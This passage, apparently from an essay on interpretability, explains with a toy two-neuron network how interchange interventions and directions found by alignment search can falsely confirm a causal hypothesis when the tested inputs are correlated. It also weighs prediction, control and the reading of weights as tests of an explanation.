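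Suppose a network copies two binary inputs into neurons *n*₁ and *n*₂ and outputs *n*₁. A researcher wrongly hypothesizes that the output equals *n*₂ and tests only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the two neurons have the same value. If the researcher may set the hypothesis's variable to 0 or 1 by setting both neurons to that value, every intervention gives the predicted result. The mistake appears only on untested inputs such as (0, 1), where the hypothesis predicts 1 and the network outputs 0.

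The post addresses exact transformation, the most general definition of abstraction, which lets researchers choose such interventions. Constructive abstraction is stricter, because an intervention on the variable may change only the neurons assigned to it. Setting *n*₂ alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the false hypothesis fails.

However, the problem returns when researchers use directions instead of neurons. The diagonal direction weights *n*₁ and *n*₂ equally, so swapping along it from (0, 0) into (1, 1) sets both neurons to 0, and the output changes as it should. The diagonal passes every swap on the tested inputs, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same position along it and different outputs. Someone who trusted the swaps would wrongly think that the network combines its inputs.

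In the comments, one reader replied that every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs, because for any finite set of tests one can construct a network that passes them all and behaves differently on the next input. The author agreed and found this unsurprising. Another reader suggested adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation, since people also want explanations of typical behaviour. The author answered that the condition would make the predictions correct but would not give a good account of the mechanism.

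Both are right about different claims. With the condition attached, we can use the explanation to predict the network's output and change it within the tested range, but not to determine which input the network reads. This matters because real inputs often vary together. For example, longer restaurant reviews might tend to be more negative, and tests on such reviews might not show whether a classifier relies on length or sentiment.

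### Prediction, control and the weights

Researchers who judge explanations by their usefulness could directly test how well the explanations predict a model's behaviour. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which causal variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. In the price task, for instance, an unfamiliar version might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Sceptics should want this kind of evidence because it compares explanations with other ways of forecasting the same behaviour.

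Controlling a model is a less demanding test than explaining its mechanism. In AxBench, plain prompting controlled models better than any intervention tested. People who only want control can reasonably ignore the mechanism.

Others want to understand the weights. One reason is that if we examine a network's mechanism and find that it adds two numbers, we can predict its answer for any two numbers, including pairs we haven't tested. In the example with two copies, the output neuron has a weight of 1 for *n*₁ and 0 for *n*₂, so we can tell that the network uses *n*₁ without needing an input on which the copies differ.

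Nobody can read a whole language model in this way, but the two approaches can work together. In the study of months and weekdays, the subspace that DAS found led the researchers to a few neurons they could examine one by one. Swapping the whole subspace would not have revealed that these neurons respond periodically.
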